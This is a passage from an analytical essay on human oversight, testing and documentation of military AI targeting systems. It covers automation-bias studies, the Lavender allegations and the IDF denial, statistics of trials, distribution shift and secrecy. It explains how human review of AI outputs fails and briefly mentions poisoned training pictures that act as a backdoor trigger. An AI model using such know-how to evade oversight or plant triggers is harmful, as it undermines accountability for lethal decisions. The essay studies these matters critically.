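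However, these rates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, and people who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The curve therefore indicates who defers to AI, but it is weak evidence of who defers when they should not.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could verify the answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, including trials in which the advice was right in the total. In a regression limited to trials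 with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets had done much better during practice (77 per cent correct against 52), but the gap in switching remained after the researchers controlled for that. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested, which suggests that they were weighing its reliability.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which it calls algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The cadets' 516 trials are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524).

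Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, and their cadets were students earning a small course bonus. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real targeting. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a working military targeting tool and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the tool, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

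According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduce aversion to the tool and promote more thoughtful evaluation. That is encouraging, but a reviewer can approve fewer of a tool's proposals and still approve the wrong ones. If explanations make people readier to approve good and bad proposals alike, lower aversion is no improvement. A reader of Schneier's blog also wondered whether the soldiers behaved differently because they knew they were being studied. The soldiers also had no backlog to clear and no risk that a mistake would kill someone.

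Research on other groups does not show a simple pattern of deference. The Australian Army Research Centre put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that people may sometimes give a tool's data no weight. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI, which is different from whether they catch its errors. Together, the experiments undermine the common claim that soldiers defer to machines by default, but they do not establish how soldiers behave weeks into a war, with hundreds of proposals waiting.

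### What sources alleged about Lavender

The best-known allegations of rubber-stamping come from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published it in April 2024 and shared its accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). Unnamed Israeli intelligence sources described Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as potential targets.

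According to an excerpt in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without having to check why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the person was male. The army allegedly allowed this knowing that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. According to Ynetnews, that figure comes from the intelligence unit's own check of a random sample, which found Lavender 90 per cent accurate and led the army to approve its extensive use.

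The check for sex is the most damaging detail, if it is true. It would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but it would never catch the same mistake with a male teacher or ambulance driver. Spending longer on this check would not have helped him, because the reviewer was not looking for evidence that he was a fighter.

The Israeli army rejects this account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denies using AI to identify terrorists. It adds that the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, that analysts must independently examine each target, and that every strike requires an individual assessment of expected collateral damage.

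Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. Elliott thinks the army may be describing its rules and the sources its practice, which is plausible, since an army can require independent examinations that its analysts skip. Kahn and colleagues, however, cite later Washington Post reporting and consider it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide. They attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, which would place the main failure with the commanders who set the threshold. A former military lawyer, replying to Elliott, objected to the reliance on unnamed sources. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the army opens its systems.

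Elliott also cites the pace of the bombing. The air force reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. Those figures are consistent with a rushed process but do not confirm the 20-second figure. Ten lawyers handling 36 targets an hour would have almost 17 minutes for each. Some of the targets were probably on file before the war, and Lavender did not necessarily propose the rest.

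### What 20 seconds can buy

An army might be tempted to shorten its reviews to save time. At 20 seconds each, one person can review 1,000 proposals in 5.6 hours. At ten minutes each, the same work takes 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing 37,000 proposals would take 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 6,167 hours at ten minutes each.

If 10 per cent of the proposals are wrong, each 1,000 contains 100 errors. The table shows how many survive review, assuming that reviewers never reject a correct proposal.

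| Share of errors caught | Wrong proposals approved | Errors among approved proposals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |

Even reviewers who caught half of all errors would approve 50 wrong targets in every 1,000, or 1,850 in 37,000. The table does not link the share of errors caught to review times, because nobody can work out one from the other. A reviewer who spent ten minutes rereading the system's own output might catch no more errors than one who spent 20 seconds, while a reviewer who quickly checked an independent source might catch many.

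A second reviewer helps much only if the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 of the AI Act requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum work. If each reviewer independently catches half of 100 errors, 25 remain. But two analysts who see the same screen and lack the same information will tend to miss the same errors, which could leave nearly 50. Either may also relax because the other is checking.

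### Testing the overseer

An inspector cannot tell from the number of rejections whether the reviews work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are faulty. An analyst who rejects exactly those 100 has a rejection rate of 10 per cent, and so does an analyst who rejects 100 at random and approves about 90 of the faulty ones.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses the same difficulty for Article 14 and describes two ways of testing compliance. One is a checklist, which an auditor would use to confirm, for example, that the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training and has a stop button. This is cheap and establishes that an overseer exists and has the right equipment. It might not have exposed the weakness in the Patriot battery, because the British inquiry found that the crew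 was fully trained but that the training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. Researchers could also compare different screens, explanations or working conditions. Langer and colleagues warn that such studies are expensive and require expertise in psychology, and that their results may not transfer from one setting to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. The law sets no threshold for "effective" oversight, and without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

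They suggest combining the methods, using an experiment when the checklist result isn't clear enough. That would save money, but it could miss the worst cases. A unit that approves every proposal without scrutiny may have flawless training certificates and a working stop button, so its checklist result would look clear and trigger no experiment. Requiring an experiment regardless of the checklist result would be safer for systems that propose people as targets.

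A basic test could give an analyst 500 old proposals, 50 of which the examiners know to be wrong. If the analyst catches 40 of the 50, the measured catch rate is 80 per cent, and the true rate probably lies between 67 and 89 per cent. The examiners should also count how many correct proposals the analyst rejects, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error. At ten minutes per proposal, the test takes 83 hours. If only 1 per cent of real proposals are wrong, a test with the same error rate would need 5,000 proposals to include 50 wrong ones, and would take 833 hours.

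A shorter test with more frequent errors costs less, but it probably overstates how well the analyst catches errors, because people check more carefully when a system often fails. An army could avoid this by occasionally inserting known errors into an analyst's ordinary work. It would then need a reliable block between the approval and the weapon, so that nobody acted on a planted target.

### The comparison with unaided humans

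Defenders of these systems reply that people also make fatal mistakes without them. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Hawley lists the accident among the warnings about human performance in automated systems that the Patriot's developers should have heeded. Both readings are reasonable, because an overseer can trust a machine too much or too little.

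The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats a 10 per cent error rate as damning in itself. Analysts working without Lavender might have been wrong in 5 per cent of cases or in 20, and Lavender's error rate means little until someone measures theirs. But the reply does not excuse a 20-second review, because even if the software is better than an analyst working alone, a careful analyst with independent information might still improve on its results.

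A fair comparison would use past cases in which later evidence established who or what the target was. Researchers would randomly assign the cases to analysts working alone, the software alone, or analysts using the software, and give all three the same intelligence. They would count the civilians wrongly approved as targets and the fighters wrongly rejected, first without time pressure and then at a wartime pace. If analysts using the software approved as many civilians as the software did alone, their review would add nothing to accuracy. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the project behind *Black Box Warfare*, compares AI-assisted with traditional targeting, but its reported results concern willingness to approve strikes rather than accuracy.

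Such a study could understate all three error rates, because cases with a known answer may be easier than typical ones. It would also measure errors per proposal, which leaves out the extra strikes that faster software makes possible. Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without these tools. To answer it, researchers would have to compare whole campaigns, using strike records that armies rarely release.

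## Documenting and testing systems that learn and change

A comparison of analysts with targeting software would measure one version of the software in one war. If the army retrained the model or sent it to another front a month later, the results would no longer fully apply. Technical files also go out of date. Even if the drone's manufacturer published everything it knew about the recognition model, some of that information would soon be wrong, and some questions would remain open because nobody knows the answers.

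### Why reading the code is not enough

Engineers write the rules of ordinary software. A program might class a vehicle as armoured if it has tracks and a gun turret, and anyone who reads that rule can predict that the program will not class a bulldozer as armoured. A learned model's code contains no such rule and instead combines the brightness of every pixel with millions of numbers, called weights, to produce a score. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels on example pictures. The same code with different weights could detect tumours instead of tanks, so the code alone reveals almost nothing about what a drone using the model will attack.

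A reviewer who has the model's weights can calculate its score for any given picture, but not for every possible picture, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades has about 10^24,082 possible versions. Engineers can investigate which parts of a picture affect the score. This exposes some errors, but it does not fully describe which pictures the model will classify as showing an armoured vehicle. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists sensitivity to training data and this lack of explainability among the problems that AI adds to military testing.

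That sensitivity can be hard to notice. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the algorithm learns for itself which colours, patterns and textures go with which label. If nearly every Russian vehicle in the training pictures is forest green with a white "Z", the model may have learned to recognise the paint. It would still score well on similar pictures, and its designers would discover the mistake only by testing it on vehicles without the paint.

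### Filling in the file

The table applies six of Annex IV's main requirements to the drone's model, with examples of what a careful manufacturer might write.

| Item | What the manufacturer can write | What it cannot know | What goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Find armoured vehicles on roads, by day, from below 300 metres | Where units will really fly it | The list of enemy vehicles |
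| Training data | Number of pictures, sources, dates, labelling rules | Which conditions of the next campaign are missing | The appearance of the enemy's vehicles |
| Design choices | Type of model, what training rewarded, minimum score for reporting a target | Everything the model relies on in a picture | The reasons for the minimum score |
| Test results | Trials, failures, conditions, version tested | The failure rate in untested conditions | Most results, after retraining |
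| Known limits | Snow, camouflage nets, low sun | Failures that nobody has met or imagined | Limits that retraining has removed or added |
| Changes | Date, version, new data, reason | Side effects on cases nobody retested | Little, but each new entry makes other items older |

The right scope for the intended purpose is hard to choose. If the manufacturer writes "vehicles in Europe", the purpose is too broad for any affordable test to cover. If it writes "T-72 tanks in dry summer weather", the purpose is so narrow that units at the front will use the system outside it within weeks.

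A large training dataset can still have gaps. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that up to 12 British defence firms may train models on Ukrainian battlefield data, which stays inside Ukraine's protected system. The firms can describe the data they used, but if they cannot keep a copy, they depend on Ukraine to preserve the exact version for any later investigation of a failure. If the five million frames were consecutive and recorded at 30 a second, they would amount to only about 46 hours of video. They also come from a single war, so a model trained only on them gets little information about other landscapes or armies.

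A design choice can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the manufacturer sets the minimum score so that the model reports 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles and wrongly reports 2 of every 100 civilian lorries as armoured vehicles. On a military road with equal numbers of each, about 2 per cent of its reports are wrong. On a highway with 50 lorries for every armoured vehicle, it reports 100 lorries for every 95 armoured vehicles, so more than half of its reports are wrong. This matters most on roads that civilian and military vehicles share, where RFE/RL describes Ukrainian drones hunting.

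Changes are the simplest item to record, but each one affects the rest of the file. Retraining may adjust any of the model's weights, so engineers cannot confine the effects as they can when they replace one part of an engine. A model that has learned to spot a new type of truck may have become worse at telling tractors from armoured vehicles. Annex IV lets a provider describe some changes in advance. For a weapon, the provider could describe the procedure, such as how many new pictures to collect and which tests to repeat, but could hardly describe the content of the changes, which depends on what the enemy does next.

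### An enemy who repaints the trucks

In June 2026, Russian military trucks in occupied Ukraine appeared with black-and-white stripes, apparently to confuse the image recognition on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the model's training pictures. A person still recognises the trucks at once, but the model needs retraining on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. The Russians can then change the pattern again, and one truck already had swirls instead of stripes.

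Nobody has published figures on how well the stripes work. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation programme, said only that both sides were continuously adapting. But the episode shows how quickly a list of known limits can become outdated, since few testers would have thought to include zebra patterns before they appeared on the road.

The stripes mainly make a drone miss its target, which protects Russian trucks and harms no civilians. Retraining the model to recognise vehicles in any paint may be riskier, because it has to tolerate more unfamiliar appearances and may then mistake more civilian vehicles for military ones. De Cubber gives the example of an algorithm that has learned to find military buses and should not start identifying school buses as military. After each round of retraining, testers would therefore need to count civilian vehicles wrongly identified as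 military as well as military vehicles missed.

An average failure rate is also less useful against an enemy who adapts. If a model fails on one vehicle in 10,000 because of a rare combination of colours, the defect is small as long as that combination occurs by chance, but an enemy who discovers it can paint every vehicle that way.

### How many successes prove a low failure rate

Suppose a ministry wants to be confident that the drone mistakes a civilian lorry for an armoured vehicle less than once in 10,000 encounters. This is a modest demand, since 10,000 drones that each pass 20 civilian lorries would still make about 20 mistakes at that rate.

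The testers show the model one lorry after another, and it makes no mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in medicine, where it gives an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. For the drone, 3/n must be no more than 1/10,000, so n must be about 30,000. The table also shows what the trials would cost if each one used up a Hornet, which RFE/RL reports costs $6,000, and how long they would take at 20 flights a day.

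| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Cost in drones | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | $180,000 | 2 days |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $1.8 million | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $18 million | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $180 million | 4 years |

A single failure raises the required number to about 47,000, and if the engineers repair the fault, they have a new version and must start again. Small demonstrations prove very little by this measure. In the Ukrainian ministry's comparison of guidance modules, each company had at most three attempts, and even three hits out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. (The approximation 3/n is too crude for such small numbers, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

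Testers can avoid most of the cost by letting drones fly past the lorries without attacking, or by running the model on recorded video. A computer can process 30,000 pictures in minutes, but the rule of three assumes the trials are independent. If the pictures come from 100 flights with 300 nearly identical frames each, a model that fails on one frame will probably fail on the whole flight. The testers then have closer to 100 trials than 30,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per cent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

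A system may also behave differently in the real world than in simulation. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a dogfighting program that beat a human pilot in simulation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, it behaved differently in a real aircraft with a safety pilot aboard. CNAS researcher Josh Wallin explained that when safety pilots switched the program off, it was often because of the novel manoeuvres that had impressed its developers. The problem was partly that the pilots did not accept the manoeuvres, and not necessarily that the program lacked skill, but a file containing only the simulated victories would have missed it. Field trials do not remove the problem either. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a model can reach level 7 on the usual nine-level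 readiness scale, which requires a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

AI agents that plan operations in several steps need even more trials, because they may respond differently to the same situation each time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) therefore calls single runs unreliable and recommends repeating each scenario to establish how much variation is normal. It also warns that a good average can hide a severe weakness in particular situations. If an agent runs 20 scenarios ten times each and succeeds in 95 per cent of runs, it may have failed one scenario every time.

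### What survives an update or a move

Strictly speaking, trials of one version of a model are evidence only about that version. An army that retrains its model every month and tests it in 20 flights a day completes about 600 flights per version. From those flights alone, it cannot show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 200. With weekly retraining, the limit is about 1 in 50. Frequent updates may well improve the model, but they leave less time to test each version.

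Moving the drone to a new theatre weakens the test evidence even if the model does not change. Suppose the drone passed all 30,000 trials, but only 300 of them took place in snow. The upper bound on its failure rate in snow is then 3/300, or 1 per cent. If 60 per cent of encounters in a northern winter campaign are in snow, the test results are compatible with an overall failure rate of 0.6 per cent, which is 60 times the upper bound of 0.01 per cent calculated from all the trials together.

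Engineers call this a covariate shift, because the pictures change while the correct labels stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes it from a concept shift, in which the correct label for the same picture changes. If friendly troops capture enemy armoured vehicles and drive them, the drone's model will still recognise the vehicles and propose attacking its own side. More pictures would not solve that problem, because the pictures may not show who is driving.

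Evidence collected before a change should still count, but not in full. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much it should count for a self-driving car that has driven through the winter and will now drive through the summer. In its example, an assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most 1 of 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000, the assessor can then count 1,000 faultless winter scenarios as roughly 120 summer ones. If the car has also completed 200 faultless summer scenarios, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence in the claim from 84 to 90 per cent. Further winter driving adds very little, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is worse.

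An exchange rate of about eight to one is poor, and it applies to a favourable case in which the new season has fewer dangerous conditions and the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. An army moving to a harder theatre, against an enemy who repaints trucks, would struggle to justify assuming that conditions are no worse. Without that assumption, the method does not give old trials this credit.

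### Models that someone else made

Few drone manufacturers train a recognition model from scratch. They can take a model that another company has trained on millions of ordinary photographs and train it further on military pictures. Annex IV requires a provider to describe such pre-trained components and how it modified them. The manufacturer can name the component and document its own additions. But if the original developer does not disclose its training data, the manufacturer cannot tell whether the photographs contained errors, or whether somebody planted pictures that make the model malfunction when a particular symbol appears.

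Buyers may not know that a product contains AI. CNAS recommends contracts that require suppliers to share information about design techniques, so that users and testers do not end up with "hidden AI". Such a clause helps only if the supplier has the information, and a supplier that bought the model from another company may have little to share.

American policy leaves very little time for checking. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the US Department of War (2026) orders its AI office to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach its forces within 30 days of public release. Completing 30,000 independent trials in that time would mean running 1,000 a day. The memo also requires contractors to document their systems' interfaces well enough for another company to connect a replacement part. That would help the Department replace one model with another, but interface documentation does not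 describe how a model behaves.

### Logs lost with the drone

Recorded combat experience could supply the trials that testers cannot afford. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a useful log as one that would contain, for each decision, the software version, the operating conditions, and the sensor data needed to judge later whether the decision was right. A car can store this data for later retrieval, but a one-way attack drone's data survives only if the drone transmits it before impact.

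How much the drone can transmit depends on its link. A log entry with the version, time, position, label and score might take 100 bytes, which a weak link carrying 10 kilobits a second can send in less than a tenth of a second. A 20-kilobyte picture of the target would take 16 seconds, longer than the drone's final approach of 12.5 seconds. With only the log entry, investigators would know that the model classified the target as an armoured vehicle with 87 per cent confidence, but not what was on the road. If a jammer blocks the link, they receive nothing.

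The logs that arrive are a biased sample because they come from places where jamming was weak. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, receives 400 complete logs and finds 4 wrong targets among them, an apparent error rate of 1 per cent. The army can be certain only that the overall rate is between 0.4 and 60.4 per cent, because anywhere from none to all of the other 600 drones may have made errors. The true rate is presumably far closer to the lower figure, but the army would need separate evidence, such as video from a second drone, to establish how close.

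Crude logs can mislead as well. An entry that records only "failure" does not distinguish a missed tank from an attack on a civilian lorry, yet a model that misses four tanks is very different from one that attacks four lorries. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also point out that an intervention hides the outcome it prevents. When an operator aborts an attack, reviewers have to work out from the recording made before the abort whether the operator was right.

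### What the Pentagon asks programmes to write down

Most of these gaps are easier to close before development starts than after a weapon is fielded. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether American rules make programmes plan for these gaps. They studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software, and its related instructions and guidance.

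They invented a programme called Targeting AI, which combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It has to work near the front, where communications are unreliable. They worked through the pathway's required planning documents for both Targeting AI and an ordinary program that calculates fuel-efficient flight routes. For each of five concerns, they rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent. They included the flight planner to separate problems specific to AI from general vagueness in the rules.

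| Concern | Rating for Targeting AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | No minimum content on origin, labelling quality or versions |
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific guidance sits in separate documents |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking a release to its data, weights and settings |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | No thresholds for retraining or renewed approval |
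| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review that verifies it |

The existing rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner, but a targeting model needs a different kind of human oversight. A person planning a flight can check a route against the fuel, weight and weather data used to produce it, whereas the operator of a targeting model has to notice when the model is working in conditions it can't handle reliably and must have a real means of overriding it. The Pentagon has published extensive principles on this, but Lugo and Davis found no fixed point in the pathway at which anyone verifies, before development begins, that the means exist. A programme could therefore field the system without documented limits on its use.

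Without a record that connects each release to its data and weights, investigators may be unable to tell whether a bad recommendation came from hacked software, poisoned training data or a faulty component from another company. The programme may also be unable to return to a version that worked. If nobody has kept the labels and their history, retraining may be infeasible. Lugo and Davis also worry that programme offices will treat a substantially changed model as a routine software update and skip the necessary tests.

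These ratings are one person's judgement. Only one of the two researchers had experience of defence procurement, and that person did all the coding. The study covers planning for an imaginary programme, not what real offices do. The rating for testing is somewhat generous, because a team that overlooks the separate guidance may fall back on tests designed for conventional software. The list of documents Lugo and Davis examined dates from November 2025 and does not include Directive 3000.09, so their finding on oversight applies to the software rules, not to every Pentagon policy on weapons.

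The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, now addresses part of the problem. It requires software teams to keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". The record becomes part of a package of evidence, alongside a list of the software's components.

The wording fits AI that writes code better than AI that recognises tanks. For the drone, it clearly covers a coding assistant that wrote the flight software and a dataset used to test it. It does not expressly cover the recognition model, which is part of the product and generates no software, or the pictures used to train that model. The paragraph's stated aim, traceability of "AI-driven components", supports a broader reading. A programme office that wanted a usable file would adopt that reading, but an office in a hurry could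 follow the narrower wording.

Another paragraph of the instruction requires the organisation responsible for each AI-enabled capability to set measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously during operation. This partly fills the gap in lifecycle management, but the paragraph sets no threshold at which falling performance requires retraining or a new approval. It is also unclear how the organisation could continuously monitor a drone that loses its communications link before it detonates.

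### Does paperwork cost lives?

Many officials see such requirements as dangerous in themselves. The January memo states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", and lists testing and certification among the possible blockers. It also creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which presumably could include much of the September instruction. Defense Secretary Hegseth said that barriers in testing now count as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

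Delaying a model can lead to deaths, which the memo does not count. If a model that recognises striped trucks is held back for three weeks until its documentation is ready, ammunition reaches Russian guns for three more weeks, and those guns kill people. Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at the launch of the CNAS report that updates may have to come within hours or days. A model that misses them becomes outdated, and Shanahan thinks an enemy can make such a model worse than having no AI.

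An army cannot repair or trust a system it has not documented. To teach a model to recognise striped trucks without making it forget ordinary ones, engineers usually need the earlier pictures and labels. If the new version starts reporting tractors by mistake, they need to know what changed. Shanahan warned that rushing AI into the field for fear of losing to China is risky, because some systems will not work as intended and the enemy will try to counter them.

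Both sides are counting delays, so a rough calculation can compare them. Suppose records and repeat tests delay every update by two days, and that without them a seriously faulty update takes 20 days longer to trace and repair. If a day without a good model is equally harmful in either case, the records and tests save time overall when more than one update in ten has a serious fault. This calculation leaves out the people a faulty model might kill before it is repaired. Counting those deaths would justify the records and tests at a lower fault rate.

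The objection is also much stronger against testing than against keeping records. Software can automatically save the version, settings and data list each time someone trains a model, in almost no time, whereas requiring 30,000 flights would stop any update. Wallin, who worries about the Pentagon getting bogged down in process, suggests testing an administrative program by different criteria from a weapon. Shanahan has proposed placing qualified testers in fighting units, so that updates don't always have to go back to a central facility. A tester could run each new version overnight on a fixed set of old and recent pictures and compare it with the version already in use. If the new version does worse, the unit can reinstall the old one, provided someone has kept it and recorded which version it was.

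## What secrecy does to oversight and documentation

Most of the people who are supposed to check a drone would see only part of its documentation, even if the manufacturer kept every old version, recorded every change and repeated the tests after each update. Much of the documentation would be Secret, and the officials who decide whether a reader has a need to know often work for the programme under review.

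### Compartments and combinations

Governments protect their most sensitive information by dividing it into compartments. Each compartment has its own list of people who are allowed access, and a Top Secret clearance alone is not enough to get in. This is a sound practice because a spy or careless officer can then give away only the compartments they belong to.

One drone can involve several compartments. The training pictures of a new enemy vehicle may come from a satellite in one compartment, while the drone's protection against jamming is in a second and the flying unit's plans are in a third. A tester outside the satellite compartment might learn that the training set has 4,000 pictures of the vehicle, but not that they all show the same six vehicles on one parade ground. A tester who knew that would check how well the model recognises the vehicle elsewhere, such as on muddy roads.

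There may be nobody on all three compartments' access lists. Suppose 1,000 people with clearances work on drones, and each compartment admits 50 of them. If the lists were unrelated, each person would have a 1 in 8,000 chance (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) of being on all three, so probably nobody would be. Managers do not choose names at random, but one of them still has to decide that a single reviewer should see everything.

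Facts that are harmless on their own can also become secret when someone combines them. American rules allow officials to classify a compilation even if every item in it is unclassified. Suppose the drone's brochure gives the camera's width as 1,280 pixels and its field of view as 60 degrees, and an engineer mentions at a conference that the model needs a target at least 20 pixels wide. At a distance of d metres the camera sees a strip about 1.155 × d metres wide, so a vehicle 6 metres long fills 20 pixels when

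d = (6 × 1,280) ÷ (20 × 1.155) ≈ 330 metres

At 40 metres per second, the drone covers that distance in about 8 seconds. An enemy who makes this calculation knows how late the drone recognises a vehicle, and so when to release smoke.

Technical documentation brings together facts that may be harmless separately but sensitive in combination. Annex IV of the AI Act requires one file describing the hardware, performance and limits, which makes the file useful but also dangerous to lose. Twenty facts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, far more than a security officer will check one by one. It is simpler to mark the whole file Secret, especially if superiors are more likely to punish a leak than excessive caution. But a reviewer who wants to know whether an operator has time to abort must combine the same facts as an enemy would.

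### Weaknesses that help the enemy

Operators need the list of the model's known limits more than any other part of the file, but an enemy who obtained it could learn which paint or camouflage net defeats the model without trial and error.

False alarms also reveal a model's weaknesses. If the model mistakes lorries carrying long pipes for rocket launchers, people who drive such lorries would be safer if they knew, but the enemy could use the same information to build a cheap decoy. There is therefore a security reason to keep weaknesses secret, and a demand to publish the whole list would be unreasonable.

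An army may even withhold the details from its own operators, because the enemy could capture the operators or their equipment. They might get a short instruction to avoid using the system in snow, without the failure rates they would need to judge how far to trust a label on a frosty morning. Under Article 14, overseers should understand a system's limitations, but these operators would understand them only roughly.

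The case for secrecy gets weaker as a war goes on. Each side recovers the other's drones and learns what they fail to detect, as Ukrainian intelligence did when it took apart the V2U. After some months, the enemy may have worked out most of the classified list of these failures by experiment. If nobody reviews the classification, the army's own testers, operators and allies will still be unable to read it.

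### Who sees what

The table shows plausible access to the records of a drone like this one. Access varies by programme and country, and an official can always grant more.

| | Model internals | Training data | Test results | Rules of engagement | Records of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Its own; not what the army adds | Its own; the army's if shared | No | Rarely |
| Operator | No | No | A summary in the manual | Yes | Own missions |
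| Legal reviewer | Could ask, but could not interpret them | A description | Usually a summary | Yes, if advising on operations | After an incident |
| Tester | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Only the test scenario | Rarely |
| Ally | No | No | Under an agreement | In joint operations | In joint operations |
| Legislator | No | No | What the ministry reports | In closed session, if at all | Summaries |
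| Public | No | No | Rarely | No | Leaks and press investigations |

Rules of engagement are orders that define when and against whom a military may use force. They matter because a model whose modest error rate is acceptable under strict rules may be reckless to use under loose ones.

No one in the table has all five kinds of record. If the drone destroys a civilian lorry, the developer could search the training pictures for similar lorries, but may never hear of the strike. The operator has the video but not the training data. A lawyer can compare the strike with the rules, but cannot tell whether the software's 87 per cent confidence was reliable. The tester may have seen the same error on the range without knowing that the rules allowed attacks at that confidence. A defence minister could in principle demand all five kinds of record, but would first have to know that the strike raised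 a question about the software.

Legislators depend heavily on what the ministry chooses to report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congress has passed no comparable law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability, so both reports could omit a target-recommendation tool.

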